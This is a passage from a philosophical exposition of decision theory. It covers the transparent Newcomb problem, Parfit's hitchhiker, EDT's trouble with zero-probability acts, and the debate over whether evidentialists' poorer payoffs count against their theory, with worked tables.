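An agent that follows EDT would two-box on seeing a full box, and the predictor can work this out, so she nearly always leaves the agent's box empty. Arbital says that EDT agents never see a full box, which is slightly too strong if the predictor is wrong 1% of the time. Of 100 such agents, one finds the million because the predictor made a mistake and leaves with $1,001,000, while the other 99 leave with $1,000. The average is $11,000, the same as for two-boxers in the ordinary problem.

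MacDermott and colleagues compare this with an agent that one-boxes if it sees the million and otherwise takes the $1,000. That agent can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. Greene says that followers of both CDT and EDT tend to end up poor in a world of transparent boxes. Whether that makes two-boxing a mistake is a separate question from what EDT recommends. The few agents that see a full box and take both end up the richest.

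### Parfit's hitchhiker

A story that goes back to the philosopher Derek Parfit has the same structure but no boxes. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert when a driver stops. She will take it to the city only if it will pay her $1,000 from a cash machine when they arrive. She cannot make it pay, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left to die would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

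Suppose the agent has reached the city. It knows it is alive and safe, and neither paying nor refusing is evidence otherwise. If survival is worth $1,000,000, the news that it pays is worth $999,000 and the news that it refuses is worth $1,000,000. Under EDT it should refuse. Under CDT it should also refuse, since paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. An agent that foresees this can't honestly promise to pay. If it promises anyway, the driver sees that it is lying and leaves it in the desert.

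Getting to the city corresponds to seeing a full box, as *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) notes, and paying the driver corresponds to leaving the $1,000 behind. According to Arbital, the likeness is undisputed among decision theories. The cases differ slightly for agents who fail the test. An agent with an empty box still has a choice to make, while an agent left in the desert never reaches a cash machine. So nobody has to fix the driver's rule as they did the predictor's, because the question "Will it pay once it is in the city?" already specifies the situation she has to forecast.

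Many people who would take both transparent boxes still think that the hitchhiker should pay. Yudkowsky and Soares defend functional decision theory, under which the agent should pay the driver and leave the $1,000. They suspect that people judge the cases differently because of how the stories are told, since one makes the reader picture money in a box and the other a death in the desert. They also point out that refusing to pay means betraying someone who saved the agent's life. That betrayal could change what EDT recommends, because news value covers everything the agent cares about. An agent that would give more than $1,000 to avoid cheating its rescuer would be glad to learn that it pays. Under EDT it should therefore go to the cash machine, and the driver, seeing that its promise was honest, would very probably have given it the lift.

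## How certain the agent has to be

An agent that follows EDT one-boxes when it knows nothing about what is in the closed box and two-boxes when it can see the contents clearly. Many agents would have evidence between these extremes, such as a tip from someone who is usually right or a quick look through a gap in the lid. People ordinarily say they know something long before they are certain of it. In that everyday sense, an agent that follows EDT can know that the box is full and still leave the $1,000.

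### A glimpse of the box

Suppose the closed box has a dirty window, and the agent glimpses the contents through it before choosing. (This example does not come from the literature.) The glimpse is correct with probability *r*, whether the box is full or empty. The predictor is 99% accurate, as before. Assume also that, given what is in the box, the glimpse is independent of the act, so a full box is as likely to look full to a two-boxer as to a one-boxer.

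Bayes' rule gives the probability of a full box once the agent has seen the box looking full:

P(full | one-boxes and looks full) = 0.99*r* / (0.99*r* + 0.01(1 − *r*))

P(full | two-boxes and looks full) = 0.01*r* / (0.01*r* + 0.99(1 − *r*))

The rule's effect is easier to see in odds. Without the glimpse, the odds that the box is full are 99 to 1 if the agent one-boxes and 1 to 99 if the agent two-boxes. If *r* is 99%, a full box is 99 times as likely to look full as an empty one, so the glimpse multiplies both odds by 99. They become 9,801 to 1 for one-boxing and 1 to 1 for two-boxing, or probabilities of about 99.99% and 50%.

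An EDT agent one-boxes if the two probabilities differ by more than 0.001, because a 0.001 chance of $1,000,000 is worth the $1,000 in the open box. The table shows the news values for glimpses of different quality.

| *r* | One-boxing, looks full | Two-boxing, looks full | One-boxing, looks empty | Two-boxing, looks empty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $990,000 | $11,000 | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 90% | $998,879 | $84,333 | $916,667 | $2,121 |
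| 99% | $999,898 | $501,000 | $500,000 | $1,102 |
| 99.9% | $999,990 | $910,836 | $90,164 | $1,010 |
| 99.99% | $999,999 | $991,196 | $9,804 | $1,001 |
| 99.999% | $1,000,000 | $1,000,011 | $989 | $1,000 |

EDT's advice doesn't depend on what the agent glimpses, because in each row the difference between the two acts is the same whether the box looks full or empty. The advice changes from one-boxing to two-boxing when the odds that the glimpse is right reach about 98,900 to 1, which is an *r* of about 99.999%.

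That is a very demanding standard. An agent might have no idea beforehand which act it will choose, and then get a glimpse of the box that is 99.9% reliable. If the box looks full, the agent is 99.9% sure that it is full, and most people would say that it knows this. But the news that it two-boxes would cut the probability to 91%. That drop of about nine percentage points in the chance of a million dollars lowers the expected payoff by about $90,000, far more than the open box holds.

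The point at which the agent should switch to two-boxing can be estimated quickly. If the box looks full and the agent two-boxes, either the predictor made a mistake or the glimpse was wrong, in which case there is no million. Two-boxing is better only if the probability that the glimpse was wrong, given that one of the two went wrong, is below about one in a thousand. The odds that the glimpse is right must therefore be more than 1,000 times the odds that the predictor is right, where 1,000 is the ratio of the two prizes. This gives 99,000 to 1 for a 99% predictor, which is very close to the exact figure, and 9,000 to 1 for a 90% predictor.

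The amount in the open box matters just as much. If it holds only $1, the agent should two-box only if the odds on the glimpse are better than about 99 million to 1. If it holds $100,000, odds of about 900 to 1 are enough.

All these figures depend on the glimpse and the act being independent given the contents. That holds below the switch, where the agent one-boxes whatever it glimpses. It also holds above the switch for an agent that simply follows the calculation, since that agent two-boxes whatever it glimpses. But when the glimpse is that reliable, an agent that isn't sure of itself might react to it, one-boxing if the box looks full and two-boxing if it looks empty. If the box is full, such an agent two-boxes only when the glimpse misleads it, so the act and the glimpse are no longer independent. The predictor would also need a rule that says which glimpse she is forecasting a response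 to, as she does when the box is transparent. The 98,900 to 1 figure is therefore a good guide to when one-boxing stops being the better news, but the table is less reliable beyond that point.

### When neither the predictor nor the eyes can be wrong

A long look at a transparent box in good light is probably wrong less than once in 100,000 times, so EDT recommends taking both boxes against a predictor that is 99% accurate. If the predictor is more accurate, the agent's eyesight must be more reliable for EDT to recommend two-boxing. If the predictor is infallible and the agent's eyesight is very good but fallible, EDT recommends one-boxing whether the box looks full or empty, because two-boxing would show that the box was empty.

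If the predictor and the agent's eyes are both infallible, the news value of two-boxing is undefined once the agent sees a full box. An infallible predictor never leaves a million for an agent that will take both boxes, and an agent with infallible eyes never sees a million that isn't there. So the probability that the agent sees a full box and two-boxes is zero, and the ratio formula for conditional probability would require dividing by that zero. One-boxing is still worth $1,000,000, but two-boxing has no value to compare it with.

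Letting small chances of error shrink toward zero doesn't settle the value of two-boxing, because the answer depends on which error shrinks faster. If the agent's eyes become perfect while the predictor stays at 99%, the value of two-boxing on seeing a full box approaches $1,001,000. If the predictor becomes perfect while the eyes stay at 99%, it approaches $1,000. If the two stay equally reliable as they improve, it stays at $501,000.

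This is why careful statements of the transparent problem leave the predictor some chance of error. In Arbital's version, she has been right in only a couple of dozen games, not a thousand, and could be wrong next time. Otherwise, an agent that sees a full box and considers two-boxing would be "conditioning on a visible impossibility", which the entry treats as a distraction from the real question. *Can you control the past?* similarly says that if an agent hears an infallible prediction of its own act, either it will do what was predicted or the prediction wasn't infallible. An agent that is sure it could still take both boxes therefore has a reason to doubt the description of its situation, or to wonder whether it is in a simulation the predictor is running.

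Infallibility matters much less when the box is closed. *Infallibility in the Newcomb Problem* argues that it is irrational to think the predictor's being certainly correct makes a difference in that case, and that people who think so are under a well-documented cognitive illusion. The scores fit this claim. Raising the predictor's accuracy from 99% to 100% increases the news value of one-boxing from $990,000 to $1,000,000 and lowers that of two-boxing from $11,000 to $1,000, but EDT already favoured one-boxing, and CDT still favours two-boxing by $1,000. A perfect predictor leaves EDT without a score for one of the acts only when the agent can also see the contents.

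CDT doesn't have this gap, because it doesn't condition on the act. It can assign a value to two-boxing even if the agent is certain it won't two-box. Christiano (2018), in *EDT vs CDT 2*, counts EDT's need to condition on impossible events as an important argument for CDT, one he had left out of an earlier defence of EDT.

### Certainty about one's own act

An agent can be certain what is in the box without being certain what it will do, and only certainty about its act stops EDT from comparing the options. If the agent is certain that the box is full but might take one box or both, EDT can score both acts. If it is certain that it will one-box, it learns nothing from the news that it does, and the value of that news equals what it already expected. Two-boxing then has probability zero, so its news value is undefined. This can happen with any choice, even without a predictor.

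Yudkowsky and Soares write EDT so that it compares only acts with nonzero probability. They then imagine an agent choosing between $1 and $100 that is somehow certain it will take the $1. It has only one act to score, so it takes the $1. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn noticed this problem in 1977. Given suitably extreme beliefs about itself, an agent that follows EDT can end up doing anything, whatever it knows about the rest of the world. Worse, the agent's belief about what it will do comes true, so its own record gives it no reason to change its mind.

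The obvious reply is that no sensible agent is completely certain what it will do. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, formalize this by requiring the agent's model of the world to give every available act a nonzero probability after every possible history, whatever the hidden facts are. If the hidden facts include what is in the box, the requirement also rules out an infallible predictor, because two-boxing must have a nonzero probability even when the box contains the million.

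The requirement has the odd result, which they acknowledge, that the agent's model of the world has to treat its act as uncertain even though the agent follows a fixed rule that always picks the same act in the same circumstances. They defend this partly by arguing that the agent is part of the world, which might tamper with it and make it do something other than what it planned. That seems reasonable for a physical machine or a person. The requirement ensures that every act has a score, but not that the score is sensible.

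### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares constructed a case to show this. An agent again has to choose between $1 and $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make the agent do the opposite of what it would otherwise have done. If the agent learns that this has happened, it will need a $1,000 hospital check-up.

Suppose the agent believes that it takes the $1 unless a ray strikes. Taking the $100 then has a positive probability, as the reply requires, but only because of the rays. The news that the agent takes the $100 is news that a ray has struck, so it is worth $100 − $1,000 = −$900. The news that it takes the $1 is worth $1. EDT therefore recommends the $1, and by following this advice the agent again confirms what it believed about itself.

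The agent's evidence is accurate, because it does end up $900 worse off whenever it takes the $100. But it seems wrong to use this evidence to judge a deliberate choice of the $100, which wouldn't send anyone to hospital. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT for keeping every correlation between an act and the world, including those that would disappear if the agent chose differently. If an agent that follows CDT were warned that it takes the $100 only when a ray strikes, it would take the $100 anyway, and the warning would turn out to be false.

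How much this counts against EDT depends on how easily an agent could come to have such a belief. Let *e* be the chance of a cosmic ray and *d* the chance that the agent would choose the $100 if no ray struck, and suppose both are small. Given that the agent takes the $100, the probability that a ray struck is roughly *e* / (*e* + *d*). The $100 is the better news if that probability is below about 9.9%, since the extra $99 then outweighs the expected hospital bill. This requires *d* to be more than about nine times *e*. If one agent in a billion is struck by a ray, EDT recommends taking the $100 as long as the agent thinks there is at least a one-in-a-hundred-million chance that it would do so deliberately.

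So an agent with ordinary doubts about itself does not face this problem. But EDT does not require those doubts, and an agent without them will never discover that it was wrong. *Can you control the past?* accepts this point against what it calls a naive formulation of EDT, which has trouble when an agent starts out certain, or even just very confident, of what it will do.

The same thing can happen in front of a full box. Suppose an agent believes that only a malfunction could make it take the extra $1,000. If malfunctions are harmless, the news that it two-boxes is still worth $1,001,000, and EDT recommends two-boxing. If a malfunction requires a $5,000 repair, the same news is worth $996,000, and EDT recommends leaving the $1,000. The agent is equally sure in both cases that the box is full, but in the second it one-boxes because two-boxing would indicate that it needs the repair.

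### Whether a deliberating agent predicts itself

A more radical reply is that an agent should not have probabilities for its own acts while it is deciding between them. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what happens when the probability of two-boxing is zero, because an agent that is still choosing has no probability for two-boxing. Spohn and Isaac Levi both defended versions of this view, and Levi gave it the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". The philosopher Alan Hájek argues against it.

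Spohn argued that the probability of an act plays no part in a decision. The agent considers what each act would lead to and how desirable the result would be, then chooses the act it likes best, however probable that act was. Bets would not reveal the probability either. Someone offered a bet on which wine they will order will consider how much they could win and, if it is enough, order whichever wine wins the bet. The odds they would accept therefore do not measure how likely they were to order it.

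Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, replies that this only shows that betting is a poor way of measuring some beliefs. He is confident that he will fall asleep tonight, but if he stood to win a million dollars by doing so, he would probably lie awake worrying about it, so the bet would change the probability it was supposed to measure. He also argues that act probabilities are needed, because Jeffrey's formula uses the probability of a state given an act, which on the usual definition can't be calculated without a probability for the act.

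Levi argues that an agent that is certain it will choose rationally has to regard every irrational option as something it won't do. He counts an option as available only if the agent thinks it might choose that option, so only the rational options are left, and the rules of rational choice have nothing to rule out. He concludes that an agent that wants to use those rules should not assign probabilities to its own choices.

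Hájek rejects several steps of this argument. A rational agent need not be certain that it is rational, and even if it is certain, it may not have worked out yet which option is the rational one. More importantly, an agent can be certain that it won't do something and still be able to do it. A diner who is certain that she will order the red wine can still order the white. If that is right, it also counts against the version of EDT that leaves out acts with probability zero, because those acts may still be open to the agent.

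Hájek's own case starts from the fact that people who are deliberating are uncertain what they will do, and probability is the standard way to represent uncertainty. A diner still studying the menu can also judge that they are more likely to have red wine than red wine followed by port, and much more likely to have either than a shot of petrol. Someone choosing between two universities may reasonably think they are more likely to go to one after hearing that it has raised its offer by $10,000, even though they haven't decided. If these probabilities had to vanish when deliberation starts and come back when it ends, the agent would change its beliefs twice without learning anything that justified either change.

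His most damaging point, at least for Newcomb's problem, is that the ban would extend to probabilities for things other than the agent's acts. Suppose Hájek is choosing between a holiday in Italy and one in Iraq, and believes his wife will worry if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can't have a probability for going to Iraq, he can't have one for her worrying either. Similarly, if an agent in Newcomb's problem knows that the predictor is 99% accurate either way and thinks the closed box is 50% likely to be full, it is committed to a 50% probability of one-boxing. To avoid that commitment, it would have to give up its probability for the contents of the box, which CDT uses to score both acts.

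In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi says that he and Spohn claim only that the probabilities agents assign to their options are of no use in deliberation, not that assigning them is contradictory in itself. This is a more modest position than the slogan suggests. *Deliberation and Prediction* (2016) agrees with Hájek that some of the arguments he attacks are bad, but says he overlooks the most plausible version of the view and the best argument for it. Liu and Price defend the view by appealing to how people report their own states of mind. Roughly, someone who is asked whether they are going to order the red wine answers by considering whether to order it, not by looking for evidence about themselves. Ahmed, who defends EDT, is among those who doubt or reject the view.

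A defender of EDT can accept the ban only by changing the definition of conditional probability. Hájek himself would prefer to treat conditional probabilities as basic, not as ratios of other probabilities. This suits Newcomb's problem, which gives the agent the conditional probabilities directly. It would also allow an act with probability zero to have a news value. But the new definition doesn't determine what the conditional probabilities are. An agent with infallible eyes and an infallible predictor would still need to decide which of them to stop believing in if it took both boxes. In the cosmic ray problem, the probability that a ray has struck an agent that takes the $100 depends on how likely the agent was to take it anyway, which a deliberating agent can't estimate if the ban holds.

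## The objection that the theory loses when the contents are known

If an agent is certain enough of what it sees, EDT recommends taking both boxes, and a good predictor nearly always leaves such an agent an empty box. Some critics treat this as evidence that EDT is a bad rule. Others make the narrower complaint that evidentialists (people who defend EDT) point to the wealth of one-boxers when the box is closed but ignore the same kind of evidence when it is open.

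### Two forms of the objection

The performance objection is about how much money the theory's followers make:

1. An agent that follows EDT would take both boxes if it saw a full one.
2. The predictor foresees this, so 99 in 100 of these agents find an empty box and leave with $1,000.
3. Of the agents that would leave the $1,000 beside a full box, 99 in 100 leave with $1,000,000.
4. Anyone who knows the rules of the game can work this out in advance.
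5. A decision rule is defective if its followers foreseeably end up poorer than other people playing the same game.
6. So EDT is defective.

The consistency objection is about how people defend the theory:

1. Evidentialists argue that one-boxing is right when the box is closed because one-boxers foreseeably end up richer.
2. If that is a good argument, it is good wherever the followers of one rule foreseeably end up richer than the followers of another.
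3. When the box is visible, agents that would leave the $1,000 foreseeably end up richer than agents that follow EDT.
4. So either the argument also counts against EDT, or it was never a good argument for one-boxing.

Agents that follow CDT are just as poor in this game, so the performance objection works against both theories or neither. The consistency objection works only against evidentialists who appeal to riches, as many do with the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument. Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, call it the best-known argument for EDT.

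### Riches for the irrational

The example of someone who empties the closed box and sees what was in it before deciding about the $1,000 is almost as old as the debate. It comes from Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, one of the founding papers of causal decision theory, which circulated as a discussion paper in January 1976 and appeared as a book chapter in 1978. (Greene cites a 1981 printing.)

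Someone who has already received the million can take the extra $1,000 without losing anything, so EDT and CDT both recommend taking it. But if the predictor is good, nearly everyone who has received the million then leaves the $1,000 behind. These people are irrational by the standards of both theories. One-boxers who cite their own wealth in the original problem as evidence that they chose rationally therefore have to explain why the same argument doesn't apply to these people.

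Gibbard and Harper concluded that if a good predictor rewards people for irrationality she foresees, irrational people will get rich. David Lewis repeated this on behalf of two-boxers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). He wrote that two-boxers never had a choice about whether to have a million, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He preferred to say that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, since the money is in place before anyone acts irrationally.

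Lewis then asked whether one-boxers have to accept the moral. He decided with regret that they don't, and called the result a standoff. Suppose the predictor now leaves a million only for people she expects to do whatever EDT counts as irrational. If that act is one-boxing, then one-boxing makes the million nearly certain and two-boxing nearly rules it out. One-boxing is then much better news, so EDT does not count it as irrational. The same problem arises if the act is two-boxing, so the predictor cannot carry out her new policy. When choosing, an evidentialist can never be sure that the irrational act has earned a million and the rational act has not, whereas two-boxers are in that position every time they play.

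Lewis's proof that a predictor cannot enrich people for choices that are irrational by EDT's standard assumes that the agent, when choosing, still expects the prediction to match its act, whichever act that is. A predictor who fills transparent boxes seems to be a counterexample, but the assumption fails in that case, because an agent who sees a million dollars knows that the money will be there even if it takes both boxes. The case therefore doesn't refute the proof, but the proof offers evidentialists less comfort than it seems to. Before they look, they can foresee that the million will go to people who would choose irrationally by EDT's standard, and that they themselves will probably find nothing.

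### Whose returns to compare

Ahmed and Price set out the riches argument in steps, which Weatherson (2024) quotes with small changes in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. In Newcomb problems, one-boxing has a higher average return than two-boxing, and everyone can see this. So one-boxing foreseeably does better, and CDT is committed to the option that foreseeably does worse. Ahmed and Price add that if everyone knows a strategy will do better on average, playing it is rational, even if it is irrational according to CDT.

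Whether this applies to the visible box depends on whose returns we average. If half of the 10,000 agents from the earlier table would one-box on seeing a full box, and everyone who sees an empty box takes the $1,000, then 4,950 agents one-box and average $1,000,000. The other 5,050 take both boxes and average about $10,900. Averaged over all the players, one-boxing is ahead by about $989,000, slightly more than its lead with a closed box.

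But each agent sees whether the box is full or empty before choosing, and either way, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one. The premise that one-boxing has the higher average return is true of the players as a whole, but false of those who see a full box and of those who see an empty one.

Ahmed and Price would reject the overall average. They objected to Frank Arntzenius's 2008 claim that EDT predictably loses money in a certain series of baseball bets, partly because he averaged over "an inappropriate population of acts". According to Schwarz's blog post on Ahmed's 2014 book, also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, Arntzenius had also used the version with two transparent boxes. Ahmed answers that "foreseeable" means foreseeable on the agent's own evidence. An agent that can see an empty box can't foresee getting a million from it, whatever the agent does. On this reading, the riches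 argument compares only people who have the same information when they choose, and it supports one-boxing when the box is closed and two-boxing when its contents are visible.

That answers the consistency objection, provided there is a good reason to group people by their information. Causalists (defenders of CDT) group them by everything outside their control, including what is in the closed box. Two-boxers then do better in that game too, by $1,000 in each group. Ahmed mentions this grouping in a footnote and complains that nobody can justify it without assuming that CDT is right. Schwarz, who prefers the causalist grouping, agrees that he can't justify it without that assumption, but says that Ahmed has the same problem with his own grouping. If we compare people who "foreseeably" do better given what they know, we are asking which act has the higher expected payoff conditional on the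 agent's performing it, which is EDT's criterion for choosing.

| People count as facing the same choice if they have the same | Who does better, closed box | Who does better, visible box |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the game | One-boxers | Those who would leave the $1,000 |
| Information when they choose | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
| Facts outside their control | Two-boxers | Two-boxers |

The rows match what functional decision theory, EDT and CDT recommend, in that order. Each theory's followers end up with the most money when its own defenders choose the comparison.

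Schwarz illustrates the danger with a dinner for decision theorists. Those who have endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, while those who have endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The CDT group eats much better, but nobody would take this as evidence for CDT. Schwarz thinks someone who sees a million and someone who sees an empty box are like guests with different menus.

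Still, there is a reason to group agents by their information. An agent in front of a closed box doesn't yet know which group it belongs to, so it can hardly compare itself with that group's members. An agent that sees an empty box knows that it does not belong with the millionaires. This explains why the comparison should change when the agent looks. It won't persuade a causalist, though, because taking both boxes is better in either group, so a two-boxer doesn't need to know which one it is in.

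### Guaranteed Payoffs

A more direct defence is that taking both boxes is right when the agent can see into both. In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed a principle that supports this, Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent that is certain of what each option pays must take the one that pays most. An agent that sees into both boxes has that certainty, so under the principle it must take the extra $1,000 whether the other box is full or empty.

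EDT satisfies the principle whenever the agent has not ruled out any of its acts, because if the agent is certain what each act pays, the act's news value is that amount. CDT satisfies it too. The principle mentions neither news nor causes, so evidentialists can use it to reject premise 5 of the performance objection without relying on their own theory. The agent took the $1,000 that was available, whatever its bank balance shows about how the predictor treated it.

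Not everyone accepts the principle. It also requires the hitchhiker who has reached the city to keep the $1,000 instead of paying the driver, if the hitchhiker cares only about money and survival, and many people think this hitchhiker should pay. *Can you control the past?* considers the objection that some rules make an agent choose a lower payoff even when it knows the payoffs with certainty, but does not find it decisive. People who would leave the $1,000 beside a full box already accept exceptions to the principle.

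The principle also does not apply when the agent is less than certain of the box's contents. Even if an agent is 99.9% sure that the box is full, EDT may tell it to one-box. Causalists will want to extend the principle to such cases. An agent in front of a closed box doesn't know what either option pays, but it does know that taking both boxes pays $1,000 more than taking one would, given what is already there. Causalists can ask why certainty about this difference isn't enough to make the agent take the extra $1,000, if certainty about the amounts is.

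The evidentialist answers that the difference is certain only if the comparison holds the contents fixed. When the box is closed, the agent's estimate of the contents depends on which act it performs, so it expects to end up far richer if it one-boxes, which is not so when the contents are visible. Distinguishing the two cases this way is coherent, but EDT already implies the distinction, and Guaranteed Payoffs adds no support for it.

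### What the defence costs the evidentialist

Suppose an evidentialist sees that the transparent box is empty, and a critic asks why the people who would have left the $1,000 are all so rich. The natural reply is that the predictor gave those people a better choice. They had a million dollars in front of them, whereas the evidentialist had to choose between $1,000 and nothing, and chose correctly. Lewis said almost exactly this, word for word, about the closed box.

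As Schwarz quotes him, Ahmed accuses causalists of clinging to an intuition about what would have happened otherwise, despite "overwhelming empirical evidence" that people who pay attention to such things do worse. But in the transparent game, the evidence is just as overwhelming that people who would pay attention to what they can see in the box do worse than people who would ignore it. If evidentialists can dismiss this evidence, causalists will ask why they can't dismiss the evidence Ahmed cites.

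In a separate paper on Newcomb's problem, Ahmed attacks the "opportunity defence", the claim that two-boxers who made $1,000 never had an opportunity to make more. He compares it with Frankfurt cases from the debate about free will, in which someone stands ready to make the agent do a certain thing if the agent shows signs of doing anything else, but never has to step in. Advocates of such cases usually say the agent had no opportunity to do otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who grants this cannot use the opportunity defence. An evidentialist who finds his argument convincing should not use the defence for the visible box either, and should rely instead on the restriction to people with the same information.

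The two theories still differ in one way. A causalist who two-boxes in front of a closed box expects less money given that choice than given one-boxing. An evidentialist who takes both transparent boxes expects more. Evidentialists never knowingly choose the act with the lower expected return, and some of the original taunt's appeal came from the thought that causalists do. But Wells points out that an act's expected return, in this sense, is just its value according to EDT. He thinks the riches argument works better as an inference to the best explanation, from the fact that one-boxers are richer to the conclusion that they choose more rationally.

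Wells has a rival explanation of why one-boxers end up rich. He supposes that the predictor scans people's brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have. The predictor then fills the box for people with that property, much as the observer in his eye-colour example fills it for people with blue eyes. Wells applies the same explanation to a game in which the agent can look inside the box, and he therefore rejects the performance objection to EDT, although he is one of the theory's firmest critics. He describes the followers of a theory that would look and still one-box as "insane", but grants that they end up richer than evidentialists. He attributes this to the predictor so often giving them golden opportunities.

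In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a causalist named Chloe defends a different measure of success in a dialogue with a one-boxer. She concludes that the sign of a rational agent is the wealth it creates in the long run, which may be much less than the wealth it ends up with. Two-boxers create $1,000 whether the box is closed or open and whether it is full or empty. This measure explains the verdict when the contents are visible without changing the comparison when the agent looks, but it means giving up one-boxing.

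### A fair game that evidentialists lose

If unequal opportunities spoil these comparisons, a fair test needs a game in which everyone has the same chance of a good box. Lewis looked for a case in which the taunt would work against one-boxers and concluded that there wasn't one. Wells thinks he has found one, which he calls Newcomb Coin Toss.

The objection starts with a case in which a distributor tosses a fair coin and puts either a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 invoice in a box. The agent has to take the box, and can either pay $3,000 for it or take it for free. Everyone agrees that the agent should take it for free.

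Wells then adds a predictor and a light. After the contents are in place, the predictor forecasts whether the agent will buy the box, and sets the light according to this table:

| | She expects the agent to take it for free | She expects the agent to buy it |
|---|---|---|
| Box holds the cheque | Light on | She tosses a coin |
| Box holds the invoice | She tosses a coin | Light off |

The agent makes two decisions. At stage one, it can look at the light for nothing or pay $2,000 to choose without seeing it. At stage two, it buys the box or takes it for free. Because a fair coin settles the contents, each plan has a simple average return:

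| Plan | Cheque | Invoice | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take it for free | $6,000 | −$4,000 | $1,000 |
| Look, then buy | $3,000 | −$7,000 | −$2,000 |
| Pay the fee, then take it for free | $4,000 | −$6,000 | −$1,000 |

Suppose an evidentialist called Eva sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor probably expected her to, and in that case the light is on only if the box holds the cheque. If she takes it for free, the predictor probably expected that, and the box then has a one-in-three chance of holding the invoice. With a predictor who is 99% accurate, buying has a news value of about $2,902 and taking the box for free about $2,678. If the light is off, the values are about −$3,678 and −$3,902 respectively. (Wells gives them to the nearest hundred.) Buying has the higher news value by $224 either way, so Eva would pay $3,000 for a box she could have taken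 for free.

Buying is the better news only if the predictor is at least roughly 96.8% accurate, whereas in Newcomb's problem EDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

A glass box removes the connection between the agent's act and the contents by showing her the contents, whereas the light creates such a connection. A coin toss determined the contents before the predictor did anything, so Eva's act and the contents are unconnected until she sees whether the light is on. The light depends on both the contents and the prediction, so once she knows its state, evidence about the prediction becomes evidence about the contents.

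At stage one Eva can foresee all this. She expects to lose $2,000 on average if she looks and $1,000 if she pays the fee, so she pays. A causalist called Casey looks at the light and takes the box for free whatever it shows, since buying never changes what is inside. Casey gains $1,000 a month on average and Eva loses $1,000. They take home boxes of the same quality, and the fee accounts for the whole gap between them. Wells concludes that the best explanation for the gap is that Casey follows the better theory.

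Comparing only players with the same information gives an awkward result in Wells's game. If some players buy the box and others don't after seeing the same thing, the buyers average $224 more, whether the light is on or off, so buying looks like the better choice. But overall, players who look and buy lose $2,000 on average, while those who look and don't buy gain $1,000. In the transparent Newcomb problem, an evidentialist can explain away the overall figures by saying that the predictor gave some people better boxes, but nobody gives any player a better box in Wells's game.

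Eva would do as well as Casey if she could bind herself in advance. Wells imagines her writing both decisions on a card and handing it to a proxy while she waits in a soundproof glass cell. If she can do this, EDT recommends looking and then taking the box for free. Some philosophers hold that a theory isn't to blame for trouble that arises only when people can't bind themselves. Wells replies that Casey can't bind himself either and still does better, so this inability can't explain the difference between them.

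### Whether Eva and Casey face the same problem

Ahmed's *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020) rejects the argument on three grounds. He denies that Wells has described a decision problem in which evidentialists end up poorer than causalists despite having the same opportunities. He finds four possible decision problems in Wells's example and claims that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each, though the evidentialists typically have better opportunities. He also offers a case in which causalists end up worse off despite having equal opportunities.

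Weatherson reports the reply's main point about stage one, which is that Eva knows she will use EDT at stage two and Casey knows she will use CDT. They therefore have different evidence about what will happen if they look at the light, so their first choices are not directly comparable. A causalist who expected to become an evidentialist before stage two would also pay the fee.

Weatherson doubts that an evidentialist can use this reply. In Newcomb's problem, the causalist thinks there is an empty box on the table and the evidentialist thinks there is a full one. If a difference in credences (how probable they think things are) makes a comparison between them unfair, then the comparison is also unfair in Newcomb's problem, the case the riches argument was designed for.

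Ahmed could reasonably point out that the parallel isn't exact. In front of a closed box, the two agents can agree completely about what each act indicates, and they expect different amounts of money only because they expect to act differently. At stage one of Wells's game, they disagree about the prospects of the same act. Looking at the light is worth −$2,000 to Eva and $1,000 to Casey, and each chooses sensibly given those figures.

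So Ahmed seems right that the fee is not the mistake, but the same question then arises about stage two. Looking has such poor prospects for Eva because she would respond to the light by buying the box, which she would do only because she follows EDT. Before she looks, she hopes not to buy it. Casey, who does not have to guard against buying it later, keeps her $2,000.

### Two cases from 2024

Weatherson has a game of his own in which the players don't need to differ in their beliefs. A fair coin lands, and the player sees it but a demon does not. The player announces "Up" or "Down", and the demon then guesses how the coin landed. The demon has already predicted, almost infallibly, what the player would announce for heads and for tails. It wants to guess correctly, and if the announcement is no help it guesses at random. The player's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

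| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, Up | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, Down | 0 | 44 |

Everyone announces Up on heads. On tails, an evidentialist reasons that the demon has foreseen whatever she announces. If she announces Down, the demon can tell that the coin landed tails, and she gets 44. If she announces Up, the demon learns nothing and guesses at random, and she gets 34 on average. So she announces Down. But a player who announces Down on tails also reveals the coin when it lands heads, because the demon then knows that Up means heads. She gets 40 on heads and 44 on tails, an average of 42.

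Gallow's revision of CDT recommends Up on tails because Up pays 12 more than Down if the demon foresaw Up, while Down pays only 4 more than Up if it foresaw Down. A player who follows this rule always announces Up, so the demon can't infer from the announcement how the coin landed, and the player averages 127.

Weatherson points out that if the 400 were any positive number below 60, evidentialists would do better, although that number doesn't affect what to announce on tails, the only case where the two theories disagree. He doesn't conclude from this that EDT is wrong, only that evidentialists can't coherently use the riches argument, since it favours their theory in some games and its rivals in others.

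That is true of the argument as people usually state it. An evidentialist who compares only people with the same information can accept the example. On heads both players announce Up, and on tails the evidentialist gets 44 while the other player averages 34. She is poorer overall because of what she would have done if the coin had landed the other way, just as an evidentialist with an empty transparent box is poorer because of what she would have done with a full one.

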